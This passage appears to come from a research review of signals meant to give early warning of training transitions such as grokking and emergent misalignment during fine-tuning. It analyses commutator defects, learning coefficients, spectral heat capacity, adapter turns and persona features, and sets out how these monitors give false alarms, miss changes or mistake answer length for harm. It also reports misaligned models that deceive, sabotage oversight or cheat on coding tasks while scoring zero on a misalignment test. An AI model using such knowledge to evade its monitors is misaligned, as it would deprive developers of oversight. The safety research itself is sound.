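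An alarm that fires at the same early step in every run can also produce the power law. On the 11 SCAN runs in Xu's fit, an alarm at step 1,000 gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² (the share of variation the fit explains) of 0.985, compared with 1.18 and 0.990 for Xu's defect. The lead is T minus the alarm step, so when the alarm always fires early, the lead nearly equals T and a power law relating them will fit closely. An exponent above 1 shows only that the alarm step is a smaller fraction of T in longer runs.

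The timing of the defect alarm depends weakly on the length of the run. In arithmetic, lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00003 moved the average grokking step from about 2,700 to 136,000, a fiftyfold increase, while the alarm moved from roughly step 1,600 to step 8,000, a fivefold increase.

Extending the power law to long runs gives impossible results. The slowest SCAN run grokked at step 115,000. The formula predicts a lead of about 139,600 steps for that run, which would put the alarm 24,600 steps before training began. In Xu's table, the actual lead is 112,000 steps, with the alarm at step 3,000. The formula puts the alarm before the start of training for any SCAN run longer than about 39,200 steps, as does the Dyck formula for runs longer than about 51,000. Any law of this form with an exponent above 1 fails for long enough runs, because a lead can't be longer than the run.

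A developer who sees the alarm also doesn't know T, which the forecast is supposed to provide. Solving the SCAN formula for T doesn't help much. If the alarm fires at step 1,500, the formula has two solutions for T, about 4,700 and 29,300 steps. If it fires at step 3,000, as it did in the slowest run, there is no solution.

Individual runs show the same problem. In two SCAN runs with the same learning rate, the alarm fired at step 1,500. One grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. In three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.0001, the order was even reversed:

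| Alarm | Grokking |
|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | Step 44,000 |
| Step 9,000 | Step 32,000 |
| Step 13,500 | Step 29,000 |

### How the definition of grokking changes the lead

Much of the reported lead in the second paper comes from its strict definition of grokking. A separate analysis in the paper dates grokking to the first test with at least 95% accuracy. This cuts the average lead from about 4,700 steps to 800 for the three Dyck runs at a learning rate of 0.001, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 for three SCAN runs. In one of the Dyck runs, the network first reached 95% at step 600 but met the stricter definition only at step 2,900, so most of its 2,700-step lead came after it had largely learned to generalise.

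The difference is greatest at the highest Dyck learning rate, where accuracy crossed the 98% threshold 80 to 87 times. In one run, accuracy first crossed it at step 900, the same step at which the alarm fired. Requiring three good tests in a row moved the onset to step 11,900, which increased the alarm's lead from zero to 11,000 steps.

The measurement schedule may also affect when the earliest alarms fire. At a learning rate of 0.001, all three Dyck alarms fired at step 200. Xu measured the defect every 100 steps and used the first three measurements as the baseline, so these alarms fired about as early as the rule allows. More frequent measurements could show whether the defect was already rising while the baseline was being set.

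### Speeding grokking up and blocking it

Xu also tried to change when grokking happens. In one arithmetic experiment, Xu pushed the weights along the commutator direction, θ(AB) − θ(BA), every 50 steps, by up to 500 times the length of a normal step. All 27 runs, including controls with random pushes, generalised at about step 3,200, so adding movement in that direction did not make grokking happen earlier.

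Xu found the 16 directions that best described the weights' path in an earlier run, then kept the part of the gradient along them and shrank the rest. Shrinking the rest by 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing it entirely prevented grokking in all 12 runs. When Xu used 16 random directions instead, partly shrinking the rest had almost no effect, but removing it entirely also prevented grokking.

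The random control is weaker than it looks because sixteen random directions out of 290,000 contain almost none of the gradient. Shrinking everything else by 75% therefore makes the whole gradient about four times smaller, and Xu's optimiser, AdamW, largely undoes this by rescaling gradients. The experiment still shows that grokking requires movement outside the path's main directions, but it doesn't show that the defect has to rise.

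In the later tasks, the interventions changed the grokking step as follows:

| Intervention | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500–17,500 | 2,900 |
| One large push along the commutator | did not grok | 1,500 |
| Repeated noise at right angles to the gradient | 8,500 | about 40% sooner |
| Gradient restricted to the main directions | 28,500 | 4,500 |
| Penalty on the rest of the gradient | did not grok | later |

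Xu describes the effect of noise on SCAN as a 32% speed-up over the fastest normal run, but going from 9,500 to 8,500 steps is a speed-up of only 11%. The 32% may instead be relative to the average of the normal runs, which would then be about 12,500 steps.

These results suggest that the defect is connected with grokking in some tasks, but a push or added noise also changes other things besides the defect. The five conditions don't include a push of equal size in a random direction, which the arithmetic experiments used as a control, so the speed-up on Dyck could come from disturbing the weights in any direction.

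### The path of the weights

Other possible signals come from the path the weights take during training. Principal component analysis finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of points, here the changes in the weights since the start of training. In the arithmetic runs that grokked, one direction explained 68–83% of the variation in the attention weights. Chance could produce much of this concentration, because a long random walk in many dimensions has about 61% of its variation in one direction. Xu compared the runs with simulated random walks and found that the runs' variation was more concentrated than chance would explain.

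The timing of this signal depends on the task. In one Dyck run, the share explained by the first direction peaked at step 600 and then fell. The peak came 2,300 steps before grokking by the strict definition, but by the 95% definition the run grokked at step 600, so there was no lead. On SCAN, the share was still rising when the network grokked. Xu therefore rejects this signal as a general early warning.

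A related measure separates the groups better. It takes ten successive weight changes, calculates how strongly they line up along different directions, and subtracts the square of the third-largest strength from the square of the second-largest. In the arithmetic experiments, this difference shrank in all 12 runs that grokked, by a factor of 40 on average. It shrank in only one of the 12 runs without weight decay, and that run eventually grokked, at step 41,700.

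The gap is more promising than the defect, which grew in both groups, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, weight decay could itself shrink the gap, and the controls don't include the two operations that had weight decay and still never grokked. Second, the factor of 40 compares an early peak with the value at the grokking step, when the change has already happened. A test of forecasting would use the gap's value several hundred steps earlier.

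### Learning coefficients in small transformers

Work on the learning coefficient began earlier and has a broader aim, which is to divide training into stages without knowing beforehand what the network will learn. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory and measures how much the weights can vary while the loss stays low. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked it in a language model with 3 million weights and in a 50,000-weight model that learned linear regression from examples in its input.

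They estimated it by letting the weights wander near a checkpoint while pulling them back towards it:

λ(estimate) = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of samples and β sets how strongly the search favours low loss. With nβ at 1,000, a loss of 2.00 at the checkpoint and an average loss of 2.03 nearby give an estimate of 30. The theory defines the coefficient only at a local minimum, but the researchers applied the formula throughout training and found that the estimates were stable if the pull was strong enough.

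They used brief plateaus in the curve as boundaries between stages. In the language model, the first four stages matched recognisable changes:

| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common short sequences, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | To continue sequences that had appeared earlier in the text |

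The fifth stage showed no significant change. In the regression model, standard Hessian-based measures did not show the stage boundaries that the learning coefficient did, so the coefficient appears to contain information that ordinary curvature measures do not.

The regression model also provides the closest parallel to unwanted changes in fine-tuning. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The learning coefficient, measured on the training distribution, fell during the same period. It therefore changed along with behaviour outside that distribution, but was not shown to give advance warning.

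Hoogland and colleagues located the plateaus by smoothing the curve and finding where its slope was close to zero. A plateau could in principle tell a developer that a new stage is about to start, but not what the model will learn in it. The attention heads that later continued repeated sequences gave a more specific early sign. They began to work together in the second stage, before the outputs or attention patterns changed measurably. However, the researchers identified these heads from their later role.

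*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) later introduced versions of the measurement that apply to single parts of a network. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) found similar plateaus in regression models trained on different numbers of tasks. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extended the measurement to models that learn from rewards.

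The estimates are sensitive to their settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a small nβ lets the search move into a different valley, while a large one keeps it local but makes the estimate noisier. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to use different settings for each of three experiments. *From Global to Local* (2025) warns that the standard search method can produce plausible but wrong values when its steps are too large. A modified version fails visibly instead, which is safer for monitoring. Tracking a single attention head through training took about 15 minutes on a specialised AI chip.

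*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) directly tested the learning coefficient as an early warning. In a 405,000-weight transformer that learned eight tasks at once, the coefficient changed at the same time as performance, with no distinct earlier event. The wider evidence mostly comes from going back after training and matching changes in the coefficient to known events. Barez and colleagues say that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition beforehand.

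Billa got better results with RankMe, which measures how many directions a network's internal activations effectively use. Activations spread evenly over ten directions score 10. Early in training the score collapsed, to about 2 for modular arithmetic, and then recovered. For addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the collapse always came before the network reached 50% accuracy, across six model sizes from 405,000 to 151 million weights. The collapse gave no warning on easier tasks because the networks learned them while it was happening.

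However, the collapse happened in the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task and model size, while the hard tasks took thousands of steps to learn, so a fixed alarm at step 1,000 would again do about as well. The experiment also gives little basis for counting false alarms, because almost every run succeeded. Only two of 144 combinations of task, difficulty and model never reached 50%, and Billa had stopped training one of those early.

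A larger language model, Pythia-2.8B, showed a gap of about 49,000 steps between the change in its activations and success on a logical deduction test. That test has only 26 questions, and the easier tests showed no gap.

### What a test during fine-tuning would need

Nobody appears to have published measurements of the commutator defect or the learning coefficient during narrow fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* examines training dynamics through training loss and learning-rate schedules, and reports that misalignment usually increased roughly logarithmically as training loss fell. This doesn't show whether curvature changes before misalignment does.

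Measuring the defect in a fine-tuning run would take little computing power. Each pair of batches requires four gradient calculations, so five pairs at each of 13 checkpoints would require 260, compared with 5,200 graded answers for the standard behavioural tests. But Xu's alarm rule would need to change, because with a measurement every 100 steps, a 40-step run would end before the second one. In LoRA, one of the two matrices usually starts at zero, which leaves the other with no gradient at the first step. A baseline from the first few steps might therefore reflect an unusual starting point.

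The most informative experiment would fine-tune the same model on insecure code and on secure code written for the same requests, measuring the defect every one or two steps in both runs. If the defect rose equally in both, it would be a sign of learning to code rather than of approaching misalignment. The comparison should also include an alarm that goes off at a fixed step, since the defect is worth computing only if it gives a better warning than counting steps.

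## Experiments on losses that begin to move together

The commutator defect needs extra gradient calculations. A developer can get a signal with less computation by recording the model's loss on each example in a fixed set, the probe set, during training. Hennick and Corlouer's spectral heat capacity uses this record and rises when the losses on different examples start to vary together. They report that it detected known changes early in four settings, including emergent misalignment.

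### What an average loss hides

Suppose a developer tracks the average loss over 1,000 examples, and the loss on 20 of them suddenly falls from 3 to 0.5. The average falls by only 0.05, which is easy to mistake for ordinary progress.

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found changes of this kind in small models. They trained a transformer with 9 million weights to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and tracked its loss on 5,000 digits from the answers to 1,250 sums. The average loss levelled off at about step 1,000 of a 10,000-step run.

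The researchers first grouped digits whose loss curves had similar shapes. The groups largely matched the digits' positions in the answer, but they didn't separate digits that involved a carry (a 1 added from the previous column) from those that didn't. At most about 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. That is roughly the rate expected by chance, since adding random digits produces a carry into the tens column 45% of the time and into the hundreds column 49.5%.

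To find carrying, the researchers had to split each change in loss according to the direction in which the weights moved. For one example and one direction, a training step contributes approximately

(slope of the example's loss along the direction) × (distance moved along it)

plus a small curvature term. If the weights move 0.1 along each of two directions, and the slopes are −3 and 2.5, the contributions are −0.3 and 0.25. The loss falls by only 0.05, although the model improved a lot along the first direction.

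Grouping digits by their curves along single directions produced one group in which 97% of the digits involved a carry. About 36% of the groups had their sharpest bend after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, while none of the groups based on the loss itself did. The 97% is the best result from up to 50 directions, which makes the method look better, but each group had at least 150 digits, so luck can't explain it.

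The same approach worked on a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that Kangaslahti and colleagues kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. Two groups of similar noun phrases moved in opposite directions at the same time, so averaging over both would have cancelled much of the movement.

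This method can't give early warning as it stands because it needs data from the whole run. The researchers took the directions from the curvature at checkpoints throughout the run, then dropped those along which the average loss had risen by the end. Random directions avoid this problem, and in the addition model they still produced a group with 90% carries, but only 3% of their groups had a bend after step 1,000.

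### The covariance of probe losses

Hennick and Corlouer don't split the losses by direction. They compute the loss ℓ on each of n probe examples at regular intervals and keep the most recent measurements in a sliding window. For each pair of examples i and j, they calculate the covariance over that window:

C(i, j) = average of (ℓ_i − mean of ℓ_i) × (ℓ_j − mean of ℓ_j)

They call the resulting n-by-n matrix the two-datapoint reduced density matrix, a name borrowed from physics. Each of its eigenvalues is the variance of one pattern of joint movement. No pattern stands out when the eigenvalues are equal, but an eigenvalue much larger than the rest means that many losses are moving along a single pattern.

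Spectral heat capacity is the variance of the eigenvalues λ. The participation ratio estimates how many patterns matter:

participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

With four probe examples, these are the values in three simple cases:

| Probe losses | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with variance 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Variance 1, every pair correlated at 0.8 | 3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.92 | 1.37 |
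| Variance 2, every pair correlated at 0.8 | 6.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 7.68 | 1.37 |

The argument for early warning starts from the idea that a new ability helps with many examples at once, so the ability should depend on directions in the weights that affect many losses. The optimiser has to begin moving along such a direction before it has moved far enough for the ability to work. During that period, the losses fluctuate together even if their average hardly falls. This seems plausible, but the argument doesn't establish how long the period lasts, and it could be a single training step.

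*The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) provides some separate evidence that losses vary together when examples rely on the same parts of a network. It calculates a similar matrix for finished models by varying the weights around their final values in ways that keep the overall loss low, rather than by following training. In a transformer that had learned both addition and division modulo 97, covariances between two problems of the same kind were much larger than those between an addition problem and a division problem, which were close to zero.

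It is less clear that covariance works better than a simple average. Suppose a change affects 100 probe examples, and each loss has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A shared movement of 0.01 doubles the variance of the shared pattern, from 0.01 to 0.02. But the noise in the average of the 100 losses has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the movement is about as visible there. Covariance has an advantage when the developer doesn't know which examples will change, or when some losses rise as others fall, as in the noun-phrase groups.

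Hennick and Corlouer's method may have another limit, because its matrix uses the same kind of loss curves that, for individual digits, contained too little information to separate out the skill of carrying. It might still do better than grouping, which assigns each example to only one group, because an example can contribute to several eigenvalue patterns. A developer could check this by computing the matrix on the addition model.

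### What else can raise the signal

In the third row of the table, the losses are no more coordinated than in the second, yet spectral heat capacity is four times as high. Doubling all the eigenvalues always quadruples their variance, so extra noise in training could look like a warning. If S is the sum of the eigenvalues, which is also the total variance of the probe losses, then

spectral heat capacity = (S²/n) × (1/participation ratio − 1/n)

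The signal therefore depends on both how much the losses vary and how closely they move together. If the total variance is fixed, the signal rises only when the participation ratio falls.

Hennick and Corlouer describe a transition by which of the two measures rises first. If spectral heat capacity rises first, they infer that training is passing through a narrow bottleneck along one direction. If the participation ratio rises first, they infer that several directions are loosening at once. According to the formula, both can rise together only if the total variance grows. For example, changing the eigenvalues from 3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 to 5, 5, 1, 1 raises spectral heat capacity from 1.92 to 4 and the participation ratio from 1.37 to 2.8.

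The learning rate also affects the total variance. When weights fluctuate around a stable point, doubling the learning rate roughly doubles the variance of the losses and so quadruples spectral heat capacity. When weights are moving steadily, doubling the learning rate makes them travel twice as far within each window, which multiplies the variances by 4 and spectral heat capacity by 16. Many fine-tuning runs begin by increasing the learning rate to its maximum. If the weights are moving steadily, an increase from 10% to 100% of the maximum could raise spectral heat capacity 10,000-fold with no change in the loss landscape.

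Using correlations instead of covariances would avoid this problem. Adam and colleagues often divide each covariance by the standard deviations of the two examples' losses, which makes the result independent of the scale of the losses. The second and third rows of the table would then have the same spectral heat capacity, 1.92. However, the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix always add up to n, so spectral heat capacity would contain no information beyond the participation ratio. Hennick and Corlouer regard only spectral heat capacity as a reliable precursor, so it would be useful to know whether their warnings still appear with correlations. If they don't, the signal came mainly from the size of the fluctuations, and a developer could get it by adding up the variances.

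Steady learning can cause false alarms even when the warning signal is based on correlations. Suppose 100 probe losses each fall by 0.02 per step, with independent noise of variance 0.01. Over a window of 20 steps, the shared decline adds a variance of about 0.013 to each loss, so the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is about 1.34 and the others are 0.01. Nothing abrupt has happened, but one pattern has more than 100 times the variance of any other. Subtracting a straight line from each loss within the window would remove this effect. It might also remove part of a real warning, since the start of a sudden fall can look like a straight line in a short window.

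Window length is also a problem in short runs. With a measurement at every step, a window of 20 isn't full until step 20, and both of Schreiber and Goldstein's DeepSeek-V3.1 runs were already misaligned by then. Hennick and Corlouer have a second version of their method for the first few steps, which replaces the window with small random changes to the current weights. Each change requires extra loss calculations, and in a model with billions of weights, most of the changes will have little effect along the directions that matter.

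### The four tests

The four settings were deep linear networks, the formation of induction heads (attention heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text), grokking and emergent misalignment. Hennick and Corlouer report that spectral heat capacity behaved almost exactly as they had predicted in all four, without being tuned for each one. That is encouraging because the settings differ so much, and a signal that needed adjusting for every new task would be of little use to a developer.

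Almost all the tests used transitions that the researchers knew how to reproduce. They located each transition directly and then checked when spectral heat capacity had spiked. This is a sensible first test, but it gives little evidence of how often the signal spikes when no transition follows. A developer also can't recognise a spike as a peak until the signal has started to fall, so they would need to choose a threshold in advance to use it as an alarm during training.

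Grokking and induction heads are also relatively easy cases for this method. Grokking changes a network's answers to nearly all unseen problems, so almost any sample of those problems will include some whose answers change. Induction heads improve predictions wherever a sequence repeats, which is common in ordinary text.

The choice of probe examples matters much more for emergent misalignment. If the probes are examples of the narrow task, such as insecure code, their losses should fall together as the model learns to write such code, whether or not its answers on other topics become harmful. A rise in spectral heat capacity would then be a sign that the model is learning the task.

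The other option is to use harmful answers to unrelated questions and track how likely the model is to give them. This could reveal a change long before sampled answers do. Suppose that a 20-token harmful answer has an average loss of 2 per token. The model gives that exact answer with a probability of e^(−40), or about 4 in a billion billion. If the loss falls to 1, the probability is e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. A test with 400 sampled answers would almost certainly never produce it at either checkpoint, although its loss has halved. (The model could still express the same idea in other words.)

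The warning might then come from the choice of answers rather than the covariance. The natural comparison is the average loss on the same harmful answers. If that loss starts falling at the step where spectral heat capacity rises, the eigenvalues add nothing. A set of harmless answers with a similar style and length would help show whether the model is becoming more harmful or only changing how it writes.

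Three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned with only one of two random seeds, and these would be a particularly good test of the signal. Each pair of runs shares a model and dataset, so a useful signal should rise in the run that turns harmful and stay low in the other. A signal that rises in both is probably responding to the training task. Three pairs are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but telling the runs apart in these pairs would be stronger evidence than a single rise before a known onset.

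Nobody else appears to have repeated the emergent-misalignment test. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), a theoretical paper with no experimental data of its own, describes the test's result as one of several that have already established phase transitions in alignment. The paper proposes measuring Hennick and Corlouer's eigenvalues during a rank-1 LoRA run, alongside behaviour scored by a judge model, and estimates that this would take about one fine-tuning run plus analysis. A single run could show whether the eigenvalues change before behaviour does, but it would give only one lead time and no false-alarm rate.

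### A warning before a first-order change

Hennick and Corlouer's result for deep linear networks seems to conflict with their theory. They argue that first-order transitions generally can't be detected early. But they describe the transition in deep linear networks as effectively first-order, and report that spectral heat capacity rises before the main change.

A deep linear network has several layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them. In Hennick and Corlouer's account, training must first reach a narrow valley in the loss landscape, which takes up only a small part of the space of possible weights. The layers turn to line up with a useful direction in the data, and the network then amplifies its output along that direction. The sudden transition is the turn, and spectral heat capacity rises during it, before the amplification.

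So the signal detects the turn and forecasts the fall in loss. The two claims are compatible if "no early detection" means that nothing is visible before the turn begins. A signal that appears partway through the internal change can still give a developer lead time, because behaviour changes later.

A network with one weight in each of two layers shows how late the loss can respond, even after the direction is settled. Its output for an input of 1 is ab, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². If both weights start at about 0.03 and follow the gradient smoothly, the output and loss are:

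| Time | Output ab | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.493 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

By time 2, the output has grown about fiftyfold while the loss has fallen by only 10%. A measure sensitive to small movements in ab could therefore warn of the steep fall in loss that follows. The loss falls the whole way, so the network never has to climb a ridge. The standard argument against early warning concerns a jump between two valleys that both stay stable. This path doesn't fit that description, although both transitions are called "first-order".

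The example doesn't show which description fits emergent misalignment. If fine-tuning starts to amplify a harmful pattern many steps before the pattern affects answers, losses on the right examples could give useful warning. If the pattern forms and takes over within two or three steps, the losses would reveal the change at about the same time as a behavioural test.

### Choosing examples before knowing the change

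Hennick and Corlouer stress that the probe set must contain examples that the change will affect, because otherwise the matrix won't show the change. They compare the problem to quantum chemistry, where researchers describe electrons with a limited set of mathematical functions and can miss the breaking of a chemical bond if they choose the wrong functions. In the simple tasks that researchers usually study, a small random sample captures most of what changes. They don't expect such a sample to be enough for larger models and more varied data.

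Covariance makes the requirement stricter, because a shared movement needs at least two affected examples. Suppose a change affects one prompt in 1,000. A random probe set of 100 prompts has about a 10% chance of including at least one affected prompt, but only a 0.5% chance of including two or more.

Adding more examples is only a partial solution, because unaffected ones dilute the signal. In one example, ten probe losses with independent noise of variance 1 are measured 20 times, and two of them gain a shared movement with a variance of 4. On average, spectral heat capacity rises from about 0.6 to 7.8. With 90 more unaffected examples, it rises only from about 5.3 to 6.9. The starting value is higher because, with 20 measurements, at most 19 of the 100 eigenvalues can be above zero, so they look very unequal even when the losses are purely independent noise. Several small probe sets, each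 for one kind of behaviour, would reduce the dilution, although more sets create more chances of a false alarm.

A developer can build probe sets for known risks, such as deception or dangerous medical advice, but preparing for a new kind of failure is much harder. Before Betley and colleagues published their results, someone fine-tuning a model on code would have had little reason to include questions about history or boredom in the set.

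A probe set on the right topic may still miss misalignment if its questions are framed the wrong way. Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4.1 model showed its misalignment mainly when questions had a classroom framing, so plain questions alone might not have revealed it at any point in that run. Asking each question in several framings, with at least one that resembles the training data, would make such a miss less likely.

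## Fine-tuning experiments: signals in the weights and the activations

A rank-1 LoRA adapter is simple enough to follow directly, because its matrix A is a single row of numbers and its matrix B is a single column. A determines how strongly an input triggers the adapter, and B determines the pattern the adapter adds to the output. If B changes direction during training, the adapter starts adding a different pattern, and this might be when the model learns a new behaviour.

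According to Rao and colleagues, Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour in a small set-up built to produce emergent misalignment. A turn in the adapter's path and a spike in the gradient norm (the length of the gradient) accompanied the transition. Rao and colleagues recreated the set-up to see whether these signs would appear again.

### Turns in the adapter's path

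Let v(t) be the adapter's A or B vector at step t. To measure a turn, Rao and colleagues compare where the vector was five steps earlier with where it is five steps later, both as seen from its current position:

turn(t) = cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

On a straight path the two differences point in opposite directions, so the value is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. The formula uses the vector from five steps later, so an alarm based on it always fires at least five steps after the turn.

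The value can also rise without a turn. Suppose in each five-step window the vector moves a distance d in a fixed direction, and random noise moves it a distance n at right angles. The value is then about −d²/(d² + n²). With n = 0.5, it is −0.8 when d is 1 and −0.2 when d falls to 0.25. A model that has nearly finished learning its task could therefore appear to turn when it has only slowed down. Rao and colleagues exclude movements shorter than 0.0035, which removes the noisiest values but not this effect.

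Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was trained on 6,000 financial questions, each with a reckless answer and a careful one. Each run had three phases of about 700 steps each, and the answers were either reckless, then careful, then reckless again, or careful, then reckless, then careful again. One version of the experiment used a single rank-1 adapter, and the other used rank-32 adapters throughout the model.

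In the first reckless phase of the single-adapter run, the turn measure spiked at step 200, but Rao and colleagues found no correlation between this spike and the misalignment rate. The spike did not return in the later phases. Instead, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and these swings grew larger with each phase. An alarm based on turns would therefore also go off during safe training, which is a more serious problem for a developer than one misplaced spike.

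The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. The spike comes from the single-adapter run, but Rao and colleagues apparently compare it with behaviour in the rank-32 run. The single-adapter run had a scaling factor α/r of 256, compared with 2 in the rank-32 run, and twice the learning rate, so misalignment may have begun at different steps in the two runs. The natural comparison would be with misalignment in the single-adapter runs, which they also measured.

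The behavioural tests may also have been too far apart. Rao and colleagues saved a checkpoint every five steps and report testing every 25th one. Taken literally, this means they tested every 125 steps, with no tests between steps 125 and 250, so they could not tell whether a spike at step 200 came before, with or after the onset. However, they also describe behaviour five steps into a phase, so some tests must have been closer together.

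The absence of a spike in the third phase is also hard to interpret. In the first version of the experiment, the second reckless phase did not make the model misaligned again. If the adapter measurements come from that version, a signal that tracks misalignment should show no spike there.

The study, which used one model and mainly one dataset, therefore fails to confirm the earlier report, but it does not rule out that turns sometimes come before misalignment. A better test would measure both turns and behaviour every five steps in the same run, and repeat this with several random seeds.

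### Gradient norms

The gradient norm is an attractive signal because most training software already records it. In the rank-32 run, Rao and colleagues saw no clear peak apart from one at about step 200, which they call spurious. The norm did spike at about steps 700 and 1,400, where the training data switched between reckless and careful answers, so it responds to abrupt changes in the data. Developers already know about a planned switch, so the norm might be more useful for finding a block of bad examples that someone has slipped into a dataset.

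The gradient norm and the turn measure both spiked near step 200, even though the runs used different adapters and learning rates. This suggests a shared cause, such as an unusual batch of examples, if both runs read the data in the same order. Shuffling the data differently would test this. If the spikes moved with the batch, they would be unrelated to misalignment.

Gradients were also smaller during the careful phase than during the reckless ones. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model resists becoming misaligned and so needs larger updates. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o wrote the careful answers while acting as a safe assistant, so they may be close to what Qwen would have written, and text that a model already predicts well gives small gradients. Another is that the careful answers were longer at first, and averaging the loss over more tokens makes the gradient less noisy.

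### How answer length distorted the results

Answer length had a larger effect on the behavioural results. In the first version of the experiment, training on reckless advice quickly made the model misaligned, and training on careful advice appeared to reverse the misalignment within five steps (40 examples). The reversal also seemed permanent, because a second round of reckless advice hardly affected the model. A developer could have concluded that a few dozen good examples protect a model against later bad data.

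Rao and colleagues then noticed that the careful answers were much longer than the reckless ones. When they made each careful answer about as long as its reckless counterpart, most of the apparent rapid realignment disappeared, and the realigned model could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They accept that emergent misalignment exists but conclude that it depends heavily on surface features of the data.

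The experiment doesn't establish why length matters. Longer answers contain more tokens to learn from, so 40 long examples may provide more training than 40 short ones. A model that has learned to write long, careful-sounding answers may also score higher with a judge because of their style.

Length could mislead a training signal in the same way. Learning to write longer answers changes the weights and activations even if the advice stays equally good. If a developer calibrates a monitor on short harmful answers and long harmless ones, the monitor may partly learn to measure length. It would then look accurate on similar data but could fail on a model trained on long harmful answers.

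### Persona vectors and persona features

Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text, usually a few thousand per token. Many researchers think a trait such as honesty corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. Monitoring a trait then means measuring how far the activations have moved along its direction.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which find such directions automatically from a description of the trait in ordinary language. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method collects activations from two groups of examples, with and without the trait, and subtracts one average from the other:

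persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

Projecting activations onto the vector shows how strongly the trait is present, and subtracting a multiple of the vector from the activations suppresses the trait. Chen and colleagues used these two methods to monitor and reduce personality changes caused by fine-tuning.

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to search for features that control misalignment, rather than starting from a chosen trait. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features from a large set, in this case 2.1 million. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning and took the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen the most. They then added each feature to the activations, checked the answers, and narrowed the 1,000 down to ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

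The strongest feature was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it responds to prompts that ask the model to play a rule-breaking character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such characters in pre-training. Amplifying one of them makes the bad advice in the fine-tuning data more likely, which lowers the training loss, but it also produces other bad behaviour.

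The same pattern appears in four open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Adding single features raised aligned models' misalignment rate to as much as 62%, and removing them returned misaligned models nearly to normal.

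Vetter and colleagues' interventions are good evidence that the features help cause the behaviour, which makes them sensible to monitor. The result does not show how much warning the features would give, because they might precede the behaviour only by the time the model takes to write an answer, rather than by many training steps.

The toxic persona feature also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, but misalignment became measurable only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. A developer using the feature as a warning would have had a false alarm in the run with 5% bad data, because no measurable misalignment followed.

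A rise in the toxic persona feature's activity might not be a false alarm when a model scores zero on a misalignment test, because a score of zero doesn't mean that the model is safe. Wang and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before, and other tests found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

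All ten features came from models that Wang and colleagues already knew to be misaligned. To see how much this helped, they repeated the first step using only activations on the training data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activations rose the most. A person would then have to read examples for each feature and recognise which mattered. Wang and colleagues leave open whether this would work for an unknown problem, and they leave the question of how to find misalignment before it shows to future research.

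### How trait-space monitoring works

Finding out whether activations change early in a run requires measuring them at every checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind, using seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

To find the direction for a trait, they wrote five system prompts to elicit the trait and five to elicit its opposite. For harmlessness, they instructed the model to refuse requests that could cause harm in one prompt and to ignore safety in another. They paired each prompt with 30 questions and recorded the activations at the last token before the answer. The direction is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts, scaled to length 1. They computed all seven directions before fine-tuning and kept them fixed.

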